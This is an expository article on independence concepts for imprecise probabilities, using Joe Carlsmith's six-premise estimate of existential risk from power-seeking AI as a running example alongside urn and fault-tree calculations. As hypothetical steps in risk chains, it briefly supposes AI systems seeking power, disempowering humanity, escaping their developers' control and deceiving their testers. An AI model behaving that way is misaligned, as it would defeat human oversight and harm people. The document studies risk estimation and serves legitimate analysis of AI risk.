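# Independence Concepts for Credal Sets in Chained Risk Estimates

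## Chained risk estimates and sets of probabilities

A chained risk estimate assigns a probability to an event that has never happened by splitting it into steps. The estimator lists the things that would all have to happen on the way to a catastrophe, gives each one a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. When each step has a single probability, the main worry is whether those are the right numbers to multiply. Often, though, an estimator can honestly give only a range for a step, such as 30% to 50%. Then "the steps are independent" can mean several things, and the range for the final event depends on which meaning the estimator uses.

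In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a chain of this kind for AI. He asked how likely it was that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The systems he had in mind beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (research, strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His six premises, in plain words, with the number he gave each:

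1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build: 65%. This came from his own forecast of AI progress.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%. The other 20% is mostly for worlds where planning and strategic awareness turn out not to be that useful, for example because collections of specialised systems do the work.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive enough to deploy: 40%.
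4. Some APS systems, once in use, seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

Most of the fall from 65% to 5% comes from premises 3 and 5. Carlsmith regarded the result as a lower bound because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. For example, someone might build the systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

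In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total from 5% to above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys the future of the human species, which is a broader claim with no 2070 deadline. A forum post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), uses the same multiplying approach on eleven claims and gets 42%. It then lowers this to 17.42% because forecasters with good track records give much lower odds.

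### Conditional and unconditional steps

Carlsmith attached a condition to every premise after the first. He wrote "| (1)–(3)" after premise 4, where the bar means "given". So the 65% there is his probability that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage, given that APS systems are feasible, the incentives are strong and safe APS systems are much harder to build. He remarked that these assumptions raise the number a lot.

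The condition is what makes the multiplication legitimate. The probability of $B$ given $A$ is, by definition, the probability of both divided by the probability of $A$:

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(A)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Treat "$A$ and $B$" as one event, add a third event $C$, and the same step gives $P(A \cap B \cap C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A \cap B)$. Carrying on for $n$ events gives the chain rule:

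$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_{n-1}).$$

This is an identity. It holds for every probability distribution in which the conditions have some chance of being true, however strongly the events depend on one another, because the conditional numbers already contain the dependence. Call a step whose probability supposes all the earlier steps a conditional step. A product of conditional steps needs no independence assumption, so it would be a mistake to object to Carlsmith's 5% on the ground that his premises are obviously related. They are, and the chain rule allows for it. (Whether people can really suppose four unlikely things and then give a sensible number for the fifth is another matter, and Carlsmith worried about it too.)

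His appendix happens to show how much work a condition does. There he reran the argument with three premises instead of six, leaving out the one about incentives. His number for the difficulty of building safe systems fell from 40% to 35%, because it no longer supposed strong incentives, and without them he expected fewer dangerous systems to look worth deploying. Those two numbers fix a third. If $x$ is the probability of the difficulty premise when incentives are weak, then

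$$0.35 = 0.80 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times x,$$

which gives $x = 0.15$. The inputs are round numbers, so the 15% is rough, but the direction is clear: on Carlsmith's figures, strong incentives make premise 3 more than twice as likely. Someone who carelessly put the 35% into the six-premise chain would get 4.5% instead of 5.1%. That's a small error, and it is small only because he thought strong incentives were likely anyway.

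The probability of an unconditional step assumes nothing about the other steps. Multiplying two such probabilities gives the probability that both steps happen only under stochastic independence, the usual textbook notion, which requires $P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B)$. If $P(A) > 0$, this is equivalent to $P(B \mid A) = P(B)$, so learning that $A$ happened does not change the probability of $B$.

Multiplying two unconditional probabilities can give the wrong joint probability if the events are not independent. Couso and Miranda (2018), in *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*, describe a roulette wheel on which the second spin may depend on the first in some unknown way. Red has probability 0.5 on each spin taken alone, so multiplying gives 0.25 for two reds. But if the second spin always comes up the opposite colour to the first, the probability of two reds is 0, and if it always repeats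 the first colour, the probability is 0.5. Every value in between is also possible, so the two unconditional probabilities, though accurate, do not determine the probability of two reds.

### From numbers to sets

Carlsmith called his own probability estimates unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. An obvious response is to give each premise a range instead of a single number, though it is less clear what a range of probabilities means.

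The standard approach in imprecise probability is to describe a person's uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The philosopher Isaac Levi called this a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has complete and precise opinions, and the committee as a whole represents one person's beliefs. The approach is motivated by cases such as two coins, one known to be fair and the other with a completely unknown bias. A person restricted to single numbers will probably say 0.5 for heads on both, though the evidence behind the two answers is very different. With sets, the fair coin gets the single value 0.5 and the other coin gets every value from 0 to 1.

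Most real cases lie between those coins. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, use an urn that behaves like a coin with a partly known bias. Of the urn's ten balls, five are red, two are white, and three are of unknown colour. The probability that a ball drawn at random is red is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, depending on how many of the three are red. These four distributions make up the credal set $K$.

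The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{P \in K} P(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{P \in K} P(A).$$

The lower and upper probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8 for red, and 0.2 and 0.5 for white. The figures for white also follow from those for red, because the lower probability of an event is always one minus the upper probability of its opposite. When the event is a step in a chain, the range from its lower to its upper probability is the step interval.

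Averaging the two members that assign red probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 gives a distribution that assigns it 0.55. No urn of ten balls has that composition, but a person who thinks the two compositions equally likely and rules out the others should give red a probability of 0.55. Adding every weighted average of a set's members to the set gives its convex hull, which here contains every value from 0.5 to 0.8. An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not an average of other members, and this hull has two, at 0.5 and 0.8. An average always lies within the range of the values averaged, so the hull has the same lower and upper probabilities as the original four distributions. Finding these probabilities requires checking only the extreme points. This is why people in the field usually work with convex sets, although Couso and Miranda warn that the habit is "not always innocuous" where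 independence is concerned.

Modeling a chain requires more than one urn. Couso and colleagues add a second, with three red balls, three white and four of unknown color, so the probability of drawing red from it is between 0.3 and 0.7. A joint distribution for a draw from each urn assigns probabilities to four outcomes: red-red, red-white, white-red and white-white. Adding the probabilities of red-red and red-white gives the probability that the first ball is red, and so the distribution for the first draw on its own, called its marginal. Doing this for every distribution in a joint credal set gives the marginal set for the first draw, in which the probability of red here ranges from 0.5 to 0.8.

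Computing the marginals from the joint set is routine, but recovering the joint set from the marginals is hard because many different joint sets have these same two marginal intervals. Those joint sets give different bounds on the probability that both balls are red. The same problem arises for anyone who has an interval for each step of a chain and wants one for the whole chain.

Part of the problem is that intervals lose information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an urn, due to Daniel Ellsberg, with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of blue can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and so can the probability of yellow. But the two add up to 2/3 in every member of the credal set, which the two intervals alone don't imply.

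### Two places where dependence can lie

Two steps are dependent within a single distribution when one step's occurrence changes the other's probability. For example, someone might think that a trillion dollars of AI-caused damage would make human disempowerment much more likely. A set of distributions also allows dependence between its members, where the probabilities of two steps vary together from one distribution to another. For example, the same person might instead be torn between a gloomy overall view, with high probabilities for both premise 3 and premise 5, and a cheerful one, with low probabilities for both.

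Here is dependence inside one distribution, in numbers:

- $P(A) = 0.5$, with $P(B \mid A) = 0.9$ and $P(B \mid \text{not } A) = 0.1$.
- So $P(B) = 0.5$ and $P(A \cap B) = 0.45$, while $P(A)\,P(B) = 0.25$.

Every probability here has an exact value, but the steps still depend on each other. Using the conditional probability for the second step fully accounts for this dependence, which means multiplying 0.5 by 0.9 instead of by 0.5.

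For dependence between members, take a set of two distributions that Couso and Miranda use in an exercise:

- One member has $P(A) = P(B) = 0.1$ and $P(A \cap B) = 0.01$.
- The other has $P(A) = P(B) = 0.9$ and $P(A \cap B) = 0.81$.

Each member satisfies stochastic independence, since the joint probability is the product of the marginals. Under either member, learning that $A$ happened doesn't change the probability of $B$. But the probabilities of the two steps are linked across the set, because no member combines a high probability for $A$ with a low one for $B$. Someone who saw only the step intervals, 0.1 to 0.9 for each, couldn't know this. They would set $A$ at 0.9 and $B$ at 0.1 and conclude that the probability of "$A$ happens and $B$ doesn't" could be as high as 0.81, when it is 0.09 under both members.

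In this example, the step intervals give the right bounds for the event that matters in a chain, both steps happening. Multiplying their ends gives 0.01 and 0.81, the same values the two members give, because one member has the low probability for both steps and the other has the high probability for both. If instead one member has 0.1 for $A$ and 0.9 for $B$, and the other has 0.9 for $A$ and 0.1 for $B$, both members give 0.09 for the probability of both steps. The step intervals are unchanged, so multiplying them still gives 0.01 to 0.81.

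Switching to conditional steps doesn't solve this problem. In every one of these distributions $P(B \mid A)$ equals $P(B)$, so the interval for $B$ given $A$ is still 0.1 to 0.9 and still omits the pairing. The chain rule applies to each distribution in the set separately and doesn't determine which combinations of step probabilities the set contains. The defence of Carlsmith's multiplication given above, which is sound for six numbers, therefore does not automatically extend to six intervals.

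The two sorts of dependence are also related, because averaging turns one into the other. If the 0.1 member and the 0.9 member of the original pair are given equal weight, their average has $P(A) = P(B) = 0.5$, but $P(A \cap B)$ is halfway between 0.01 and 0.81. That is 0.41, far above the product of 0.25. Under the average, $A$ happening is evidence that the 0.9 member was the right one, which makes $B$ more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a milder example in which two committee members both think $X$ and $Y$ are independent, but one rates each event at 1/3 and the other at 2/3. Their averaged opinion gives 5/18 for both events together, where independence would require 1/4.

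The convex hull of a set of distributions contains all their weighted averages, so even when every original distribution makes the steps independent, the hull will usually contain many that don't. Requiring every member of a convex set to satisfy stochastic independence is therefore too strict, and definitions of independence for credal sets have to use a different condition, for instance requiring independence only at the extreme points.

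## Unknown interaction: bounds when nothing is known about how steps relate

Suppose an estimator has an interval for each step and no idea how the steps are related. The cautious course is to keep every joint distribution that fits the intervals. Couso and colleagues call this model unknown interaction. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the marginal sets for two steps, the joint set is

$$K = \{P : P_1 \in K_1 \text{ and } P_2 \in K_2\},$$

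where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the marginals of $P$. There is no other requirement. The two steps may be independent under $P$, or always happen together, or never do. Destercke, in *Independence concepts in evidence theory*, describes the model as one that takes in all possible dependency structures. In betting terms, the estimator has views about bets on the first step and bets on the second, but no separate view about a bet that both will happen.

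Couso and colleagues reach this set through a condition they call independence of the marginal sets. A joint credal set meets the condition if, for every $P_1$ in $K_1$ and every $P_2$ in $K_2$, some member of the joint set has $P_1$ and $P_2$ as its marginals. The steps are then separately specified, so learning the true probability of the first would not narrow the interval for the second. The earlier pair of distributions, with 0.1 for both events in one and 0.9 for both in the other, fails the condition because learning that $A$ had probability 0.1 would reveal that $B$ did too. Many joint sets with the same marginals meet the condition. Unknown interaction is the largest of them, and it is the set an estimator gets by adding no further judgement.

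The two ten-ball urns from the previous section show how much unknown interaction allows. The probability of red is between 0.5 and 0.8 for the first urn and between 0.3 and 0.7 for the second. Someone draws a ball from each urn by an unspecified procedure. In one possible procedure, given by Couso and colleagues, the balls in each urn are numbered 1 to 10 and a single random number selects the ball from both urns. Each ball still has a one in ten chance of being drawn, so both intervals still hold, but the numbering now determines which colours come up together.

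Couso and Miranda set an exercise on this. They give the outcomes red-red, red-white, white-red and white-white the probabilities 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and ask for an experiment that would produce them. Numbered balls will do it:

- Numbers 1 and 2 are red in both urns.
- Numbers 3 to 6 are red in the first urn and white in the second.
- Numbers 7 to 9 are white in the first and red in the second.
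- Number 10 is white in both.

The first urn then has six red balls and the second has five, which is consistent with what is known about their contents. The probability of drawing two reds is 0.2 here, not the 0.3 that multiplying 0.6 by 0.5 would give.

### The Fréchet bounds

The probabilities of the individual steps bound the probability that all of them happen. For two events whose probabilities are exactly $a$ and $b$, the probability that both happen is at most the smaller of $a$ and $b$, because both happening can't be more probable than either event is.

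For the other end, look at failures. The first event fails with probability $1-a$ and the second with probability $1-b$. The probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of these, since the sum counts the case where both fail twice. So both happen with probability at least $1-(1-a)-(1-b)$, or $a+b-1$. If that is negative, zero is the better bound. The same argument works for any number of events:

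$$\max\bigl(0,\; a_1 + \dots + a_n - (n-1)\bigr) \;\le\; P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n) \;\le\; \min(a_1, \dots, a_n).$$

These are the Fréchet bounds, after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Neither side ever falls when one of the $a_i$ rises. With intervals in place of exact numbers, the lower bound therefore uses all the lower probabilities and the upper bound all the upper ones:

$$\underline{P}(\text{all}) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_i \underline{P}(A_i) - (n-1)\Bigr), \qquad \overline{P}(\text{all}) = \min_i \overline{P}(A_i).$$

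Putting every step at its lower end at once is legitimate here because the steps are separately specified.

The formulas use equals signs because some joint distribution attains each bound. We can show this by picking a point at random on a line one unit long.

- **Upper bound.** Give each step a stretch of the line as long as its probability, starting from the left end, and let the step happen when the point lands in its stretch. The stretches nest inside one another, so all the steps happen exactly when the point lands in the shortest one.
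- **Lower bound.** Mark the stretches where steps fail, each $1-a_i$ long, and lay them end to end. If they all fit, every step happens on the part left over, whose length is $a_1 + \dots + a_n - (n-1)$. If they don't fit, wrap the excess round to the start. The failures then cover the whole line, and the probability that every step happens is zero.

In both arrangements each step keeps its own probability, so unknown interaction admits both. Averaging the two gives every value in between.

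For two reds from the urns, the lower probabilities add up to 0.8, which is less than 1, so the lower bound is 0. The upper bound is 0.7, the smaller of 0.8 and 0.7. With numbered balls, the probability is 0.7 when the second urn has seven reds and each shares its number with a red in the first. It is 0 when no number is red in both urns. Multiplying the endpoints of the intervals would give 0.15 to 0.56, which leaves out possible values below 0.15 and above 0.56.

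The bounds are even wider for the probability that the two balls have the same colour. Suppose each urn has five red balls. The colours always match if the red balls have the same five numbers in both urns, and never match if the red balls in one urn have the five numbers that the red balls in the other lack. The probability of a match can therefore be anywhere in [0, 1], so it is not constrained at all.

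### A chain of six steps

In a chain of six steps, each with an unconditional probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the lower probabilities add up to 4.2. The chain's lower bound is above zero only if that sum exceeds 5, so the Fréchet interval is 0 to 0.9. The table compares this interval with the product of the step probabilities, and does the same for chains whose steps are all more likely.

| Probability of each step | Fréchet interval | Product |
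|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.9 | 0.118 to 0.531 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.735 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.941 |

At 0.95 the lower bound starts to be useful. Each of the six steps fails 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 30%, whatever the dependence, and the lower bound is 0.70. The product is slightly higher because independent failures occasionally coincide. For a six-step chain, the lower bound is above zero only if the lower probabilities average more than 5/6.

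The upper bound helps when one step is unlikely. If an estimator is confident that some step has a probability of at most 2%, they can be just as confident that the whole chain has a probability of at most 2%, however the steps relate.

These bounds apply to steps with unconditional probabilities. Carlsmith's six probabilities are conditional, so by the chain rule the probability of all six steps is their product, 5%, and no bounds are needed. If we read the same numbers as unconditional, we could conclude only that this probability lies between 0 and 40%.

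### From Boole to fault trees

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) point out in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that in 1854 George Boole already knew the bounds on the probability that two events both happen. They credit Fréchet (1935) with proving, in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, that these are the best possible bounds when nothing is known about dependence.

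Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, trace the modern treatment to Theodore Hailperin, who in 1965 restated Boole's problem as a linear program. A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns have to satisfy linear constraints. Here the unknowns are the probabilities of every combination of events happening or not happening. For the urns there are four, and the program is to minimise or maximise $p_{RR}$ subject to

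$$0.5 \le p_{RR} + p_{RW} \le 0.8, \qquad 0.3 \le p_{RR} + p_{WR} \le 0.7,$$

with all four at least zero and adding up to 1. The answers are 0 and 0.7, as before.

Unlike the formula, this method lets an estimator add whatever else they know. Suppose they learn that both balls come up white at most one time in ten. Adding the constraint $p_{WW} \le 0.1$ lowers the upper probability of two reds from 0.7 to 0.6.

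The calculation grows quickly with the number of steps, because a chain of $n$ steps has $2^n$ combinations of outcomes, which is 64 for six steps and over a million for twenty. There is probably no general way around this. Kaski and colleagues studied the probability that at least one of several events happens, which covers chains too, since a chain breaks when at least one step fails. They proved that finding the best possible bounds is NP-hard once the input includes the probabilities of some pairs of events happening together, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of events grows. This matters for an engineering model with hundreds of components, but any laptop can compute the bounds for a six-step argument about AI.

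Engineers face this problem in fault trees, diagrams that break a system failure down into component failures joined by "and" and "or". In a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson and colleagues reworked a 1981 example about a pressure tank. A pump fills the tank, and a pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full. If the switch fails, a timer is supposed to cut the power after 60 seconds. The tank ruptures if it is defective, if the relay that runs the pump fails, or if the pressure switch and the backup circuit both fail. The component failure probabilities range from 5 to 100 in a million per use.

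Assuming independence gives a rupture probability of about 3.5 in 100,000. With no assumption about dependence, the probability ranges from 3 to 14 in 100,000, so the risk could be four times the independence estimate. Almost all of the increase comes from the one "and" condition, which requires both the switch and the backup to fail. Under independence, both fail less than twice in 100 million uses, which is too rare to affect the total. If their failures tend to coincide, both could fail as often as once in 10,000 uses, nearly three times the independence estimate for all causes of rupture combined.

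Ferson and colleagues also ran the tree assuming independence for some components, perfect dependence for others, and a mild correlation between the switch and its backup, with no assumption about the pump relay. The range shrank to almost a single number, again about 3.5 in 100,000. When they withdrew only the assumption about the switch and its backup, the top of the range went back up to 13.5 in 100,000. An analyst with time to investigate only one dependence in this system would therefore choose that one. They generally advise that the default "should be no assumption rather than an independence assumption".

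### Too wide to use?

A chained risk estimate consists entirely of "ands", so following the advice there gives wide bounds. Learning that a catastrophe has a probability between 0 and 0.9 would probably not change any decision. Couso, Moral and Walley concede that unknown interaction is very imprecise. In *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities* (2000), they identify two more demanding concepts, strong and epistemic independence, as the ones that seem to apply most often.

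Another drawback for chains is that the upper bound depends only on the step with the smallest upper probability, so deleting the other five steps would not change it. The lower bound cannot rise as steps are added. People split a risk into steps to learn something from each one, but under unknown interaction most of that work does not affect the answer.

Robert Williamson, whose 1989 thesis Ferson and colleagues quote, granted that the bounds "can rapidly become quite loose". He took this as a warning against assuming independence just to get a single value at the end. Ferson and colleagues say that if an interval is already as tight as the inputs allow, an analyst who wants a narrower one needs evidence about the step probabilities or the dependence between them. Without that evidence, they consider the narrower answer "wishful thinking".

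Every value from 0 to 0.9 belongs to some joint distribution that fits the six step intervals, so a person who reports 0.118 to 0.531 has used a judgement that isn't in those intervals. But someone who has thought about six steps for long enough to give each an interval will rarely be completely ignorant of how they relate, so unknown interaction will rarely be a good description of what they believe. Even a modest judgement helps. If the earlier steps never make a later one less likely, the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.118. Unknown interaction seems more useful as a first calculation, to find out how much of the final figure will rest on judgements about dependence, than as the estimate itself.

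It is also doubtful whether unknown interaction should count as a kind of independence. Couso and colleagues say that it doesn't generalise the ordinary notion. Even when both probabilities are exact, it doesn't reduce to multiplying them, as in the roulette wheel example. It also allows one step to be evidence about another. Before the draws, the probability that the second ball is red is between 0.3 and 0.7. Once the first ball's colour is known, whichever colour it is, that interval widens to [0, 1]. This widening, called dilation, happens because the joint set includes distributions under which the colours always match and others under which they never do.

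## Epistemic irrelevance and epistemic independence

People who call two things independent usually mean that learning about one would not change their opinion of the other, which rules out this kind of widening. Epistemic irrelevance expresses this idea as a condition on credal sets.

Take a joint credal set $K$ for two experiments, with marginal set $K_2$ for the second. Each member $P$ of $K$ has a conditional distribution for the second experiment given an outcome $x$ of the first, written $P_2(\cdot \mid x)$. The first experiment is epistemically irrelevant to the second if these conditional distributions, collected over all members of $K$, make up $K_2$ again:

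$$\{P_2(\cdot \mid x) : P \in K\} = K_2 \quad \text{for every outcome } x.$$

The condition applies to the set as a whole, so a single member may give red a higher probability after a red ball than after a white one, provided that both values lie within the original interval. If $K$ has only one member, the two probabilities must be equal, and the condition reduces to stochastic independence (as long as every outcome has positive probability).

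Peter Walley set out epistemic irrelevance in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Isaac Levi had already defined a relation he called confirmational irrelevance, and Cozman notes in *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* that the two are identical for convex credal sets that include their boundaries. Levi also saw that his relation differed from requiring every distribution in the set to satisfy stochastic independence.

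Walley interpreted credal sets in terms of betting, which also makes irrelevance easy to explain. Someone whose probability interval for red on the second ball is 0.3 to 0.7 will pay up to 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if that ball is red, and will sell it for 0.7 or more. Between those prices, they make no commitment to buy or sell. The first ball is irrelevant to the second if seeing it would not change these two prices or which other bets on the second ball they would accept.

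### The irrelevant natural extension

An estimator usually starts with the marginal sets and a judgement of irrelevance, and has to build the joint set from them. The cautious choice is again the largest set that fits, which for this judgement is the irrelevant natural extension. To construct it:

1. Choose a distribution $P_1$ from $K_1$ for the first experiment.
2. For each outcome $x$ of the first experiment, choose a distribution $P_2(\cdot \mid x)$ from $K_2$ for the second. The choices for different outcomes don't have to match.
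3. Multiply them to get a joint distribution, $P(x, y) = P_1(x)\,P_2(y \mid x)$.
4. Collect the joint distributions that result from all possible choices.

Irrelevance requires every conditional distribution to lie in $K_2$, so no joint set that fits the judgement can contain a distribution outside this collection. The collection also satisfies irrelevance, because every member of $K_2$ occurs as a conditional distribution after every outcome, and the overall distribution for the second experiment is a weighted average of members of $K_2$, which stays in $K_2$ if that set is convex.

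De Cooman and Miranda (2014) show in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles* that the same construction works with bets. If the person accepts a bet on the second ball and judges the first ball irrelevant to the second, they would still accept the bet after seeing a red first ball. They should therefore accept now a version of the bet that lapses unless the first ball is red, and another that lapses unless it is white. Combining all such bets with the ones they accept on the first ball gives everything the judgement commits them to.

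### Three urns

In an example from Couso and colleagues, the first ball comes from the same urn as before. If it is red, the second ball comes from urn 2, and if it is white, from urn 3. Like the earlier second urn, urns 2 and 3 each have three to seven red out of ten balls, but the number of red balls may differ between them.

Whichever urn supplies the second ball, its probability of being red is between 0.3 and 0.7. Learning the first colour therefore leaves the interval unchanged, and the first ball is epistemically irrelevant to the second. Write $p$ for the probability that the first ball is red, $q_r$ for the probability of red from urn 2 and $q_w$ for the probability of red from urn 3. The probability that the two colours match is

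$$p\,q_r + (1-p)(1-q_w).$$

The probability of drawing the same colour is largest when urn 2 has seven red balls and urn 3 has three. It then equals $0.7p + 0.7(1-p)$, which is 0.7 for any $p$. Swapping the contents of the two urns gives the minimum, 0.3. The same-colour interval is therefore [0.30, 0.70], compared with [0, 1] under unknown interaction.

Betting leads to the same lower bound. The person will pay 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if the second ball is red, with the deal called off unless the first ball is red. They will also pay 0.30 for the same kind of ticket on white, called off unless the first ball is white. Exactly one of these deals goes ahead, so together they cost 0.30 and pay 1 if the colours match. The person will therefore pay 0.30 for a bet on a match.

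The joint set has eight extreme points, one for each choice of interval endpoints for $p$, $q_r$ and $q_w$. The draws are stochastically independent at the four points where $q_r = q_w$, and dependent at the other four. For example, with $p = 0.8$, $q_r = 0.7$ and $q_w = 0.3$, the probability of two reds is 0.56. The second ball is red with probability 0.62 overall, so under stochastic independence the probability of two reds would be $0.8 \times 0.62$, or about 0.50.

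Suppose now that someone sees only the second ball, and it is red. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{first red} \mid \text{second red}) = \frac{p\,q_r}{p\,q_r + (1-p)\,q_w}.$$

The values just used give $0.56/0.62$, or 0.903. At the other extreme, $p = 0.5$, $q_r = 0.3$ and $q_w = 0.7$ give 0.3. The interval for the first ball has widened from [0.5, 0.8] to [0.3, 0.903], and a white second ball would have widened it by the same amount. This is dilation again. The second ball's colour is evidence about which urn it came from, but nobody knows which of the two urns has more red balls, so the evidence could favour either urn.

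The second ball is thus relevant to the first, although the first is irrelevant to the second. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, argues that this asymmetry is natural, though it looks odd to anyone used to stochastic independence, which is symmetric. He quotes the statistician Philip Dawid, who doubted that irrelevance in one direction should have to imply irrelevance in the other. He also gives an example in which smoking affects lung cancer and lung cancer affects a test result. Most people would draw the arrows in that order and feel that reversing them changed the meaning, although both drawings encode the same assumptions under stochastic independence. Risk chains also have a direction, and an assessor working forward through the steps needs to know whether earlier steps are relevant to later ones, but may have no view about the reverse.

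### Irrelevance in both directions

Walley obtained a symmetric concept, epistemic independence, by requiring each of two experiments to be epistemically irrelevant to the other, an approach that Cozman traces to Keynes. The independent natural extension is the largest joint set that satisfies this requirement. It contains the joint distributions that lie in both irrelevant natural extensions, one for each direction of irrelevance.

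For the original two urns, this means keeping every joint distribution in which the probability that the second ball is red is between 0.3 and 0.7 given either colour of the first, and the probability that the first is red is between 0.5 and 0.8 given either colour of the second. The three-urn distribution with a 0.70 chance of matching colours is now excluded, because it gives the first ball a 0.903 probability of being red when the second is red.

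The highest remaining probability of a match comes from a distribution that is at three of the limits at once:

- Given a red first ball, the second is red with probability 0.7, so red-red and red-white are in the ratio 7 to 3.
- Given a red second ball, the first is red with probability 0.8, so red-red and white-red are in the ratio 4 to 1.
- Given a white second ball, the first is red with probability 0.5, so red-white and white-white are equally likely.

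These ratios fix the probabilities of red-red, red-white, white-red and white-white at 28/59, 12/59, 7/59 and 12/59. The colours therefore match with probability 40/59, which is the upper bound. The lower bound is 19/59, so the same-colour interval is [0.322, 0.678]. The distribution is an extreme point of the joint set. It does not factorize, because it gives two reds a probability of 0.475, while the product of the marginal probabilities of red is 0.402.

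Adding the second direction narrowed the interval by only about 0.02 at each end. The extra judgement is also demanding when a chain has many steps. For de Cooman and Miranda, several variables are epistemically independent only if learning any number of them would leave beliefs about the rest unchanged. With six steps, this involves 602 judgements, one for each way to pick a group of steps to learn about and a separate group to hold beliefs about. Many of these follow from others, but an assessor who only wants earlier steps to be irrelevant to each new step has to make just five.

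Definitions also differ in what the person learns. Walley's considers learning the exact outcome, whereas De Bock (2018), in *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces*, prefers to require that partial information, such as the news that an unknown number is even, also be irrelevant. The two versions agree for a step that either happens or doesn't.

### Asking the question about a risk chain

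Suppose an assessor gives a range of 20% to 50% for an AI system escaping its developer's control, and 30% to 60% for governments failing to agree on limits for such systems. To test whether the first step is irrelevant to the second, the assessor can imagine learning that an escape has happened and ask whether they would still give 30% to 60% for the second. Many people would lower that range because they would expect an escape to frighten governments into agreeing. The first step is then relevant to the second, and the chain should use the range they would give after learning of the escape.

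This question is about the assessor's opinions, and a question about causes can have a different answer. Two laboratories with no contact may each train a system that deceives its testers. Neither event causes the other, but most assessors who learned of the first would raise their range for the second, because the first suggests that such deception is hard to prevent. The opposite happens with the three urns, where the first colour physically affects the second draw but the range does not change, because the person knows the same about urn 2 as about urn 3. Something similar could happen in a risk chain if an early accident determined which of two agencies handled the next one, and the assessor knew equally little about both.

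The definition also requires the range to stay the same if the first step does not happen. This makes no sense for some chains. For example, the disempowerment in Carlsmith's fifth premise can't happen without the power-seeking in his fourth. Couso and colleagues assume throughout that every combination of outcomes is possible. When a combination is impossible, the assessor has to give the later step a conditional range from the start.

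An unchanged range also does not rule out a link between the step probabilities. The earlier pair of distributions, in which $A$ and $B$ both have probability 0.1 or both have 0.9, satisfies epistemic independence despite such a link. The irrelevant natural extension would add distributions that combine 0.9 for $A$ with 0.1 for $B$, which the assessor has ruled out. Before using the extension, the assessor needs to check both that the range would stay the same and that they know of no such link.

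### Is it too weak to count as independence?

A critic can fairly ask why the term "independence" applies when the first ball determines which urn the second is drawn from. De Bock accepts that irrelevance allows some correlation and describes it as "almost" stochastic independence. He argues that in many applications people assume exact independence for mathematical convenience, and that an approximate condition is more realistic.

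How approximate the independence is depends on the width of the intervals. De Bock gives an example of two coins, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4 whatever the other coin shows. One distribution that fits these intervals makes the coins strongly dependent. Each coin has an even chance of heads overall, but the second is three times as likely to land heads after tails on the first as after heads. If the interval were 0.45 to 0.55, the result of the first coin could change the second coin's probability of heads by at most 0.10. Risk assessors tend to have wide intervals for the steps they understand least, so a judgement of irrelevance rules out little dependence for those steps.

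Whether strong independence is appropriate depends on what the credal set represents. On one view, a correct probability distribution exists and the set contains the candidates for it. If so, and if the steps are known to be stochastically independent, it makes sense to use strong independence, which admits only products of one marginal distribution from each set, together with averages of those products. But an expert's opinion may itself be imprecise, with no exact distribution that further questioning could uncover. In that case, according to *Epistemic irrelevance in credal nets* (de Cooman, Hermans and colleagues, 2010), strong independence is in general an inadequate model and can produce overconfident conclusions, which epistemic irrelevance avoids because it is a condition on the set alone.

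Couso, Moral and Walley, who devised the urn examples, disagreed in 1999 about when each concept applies. Walley expected epistemic independence and irrelevance to be the most widely applicable concepts where no random mechanism is known, since they don't assume one. Couso and Moral thought strong independence was applicable whenever causally unrelated physical procedures produce the two outcomes. All three agreed that nobody had yet found a betting justification for strong independence that didn't assume underlying stochastic independence.

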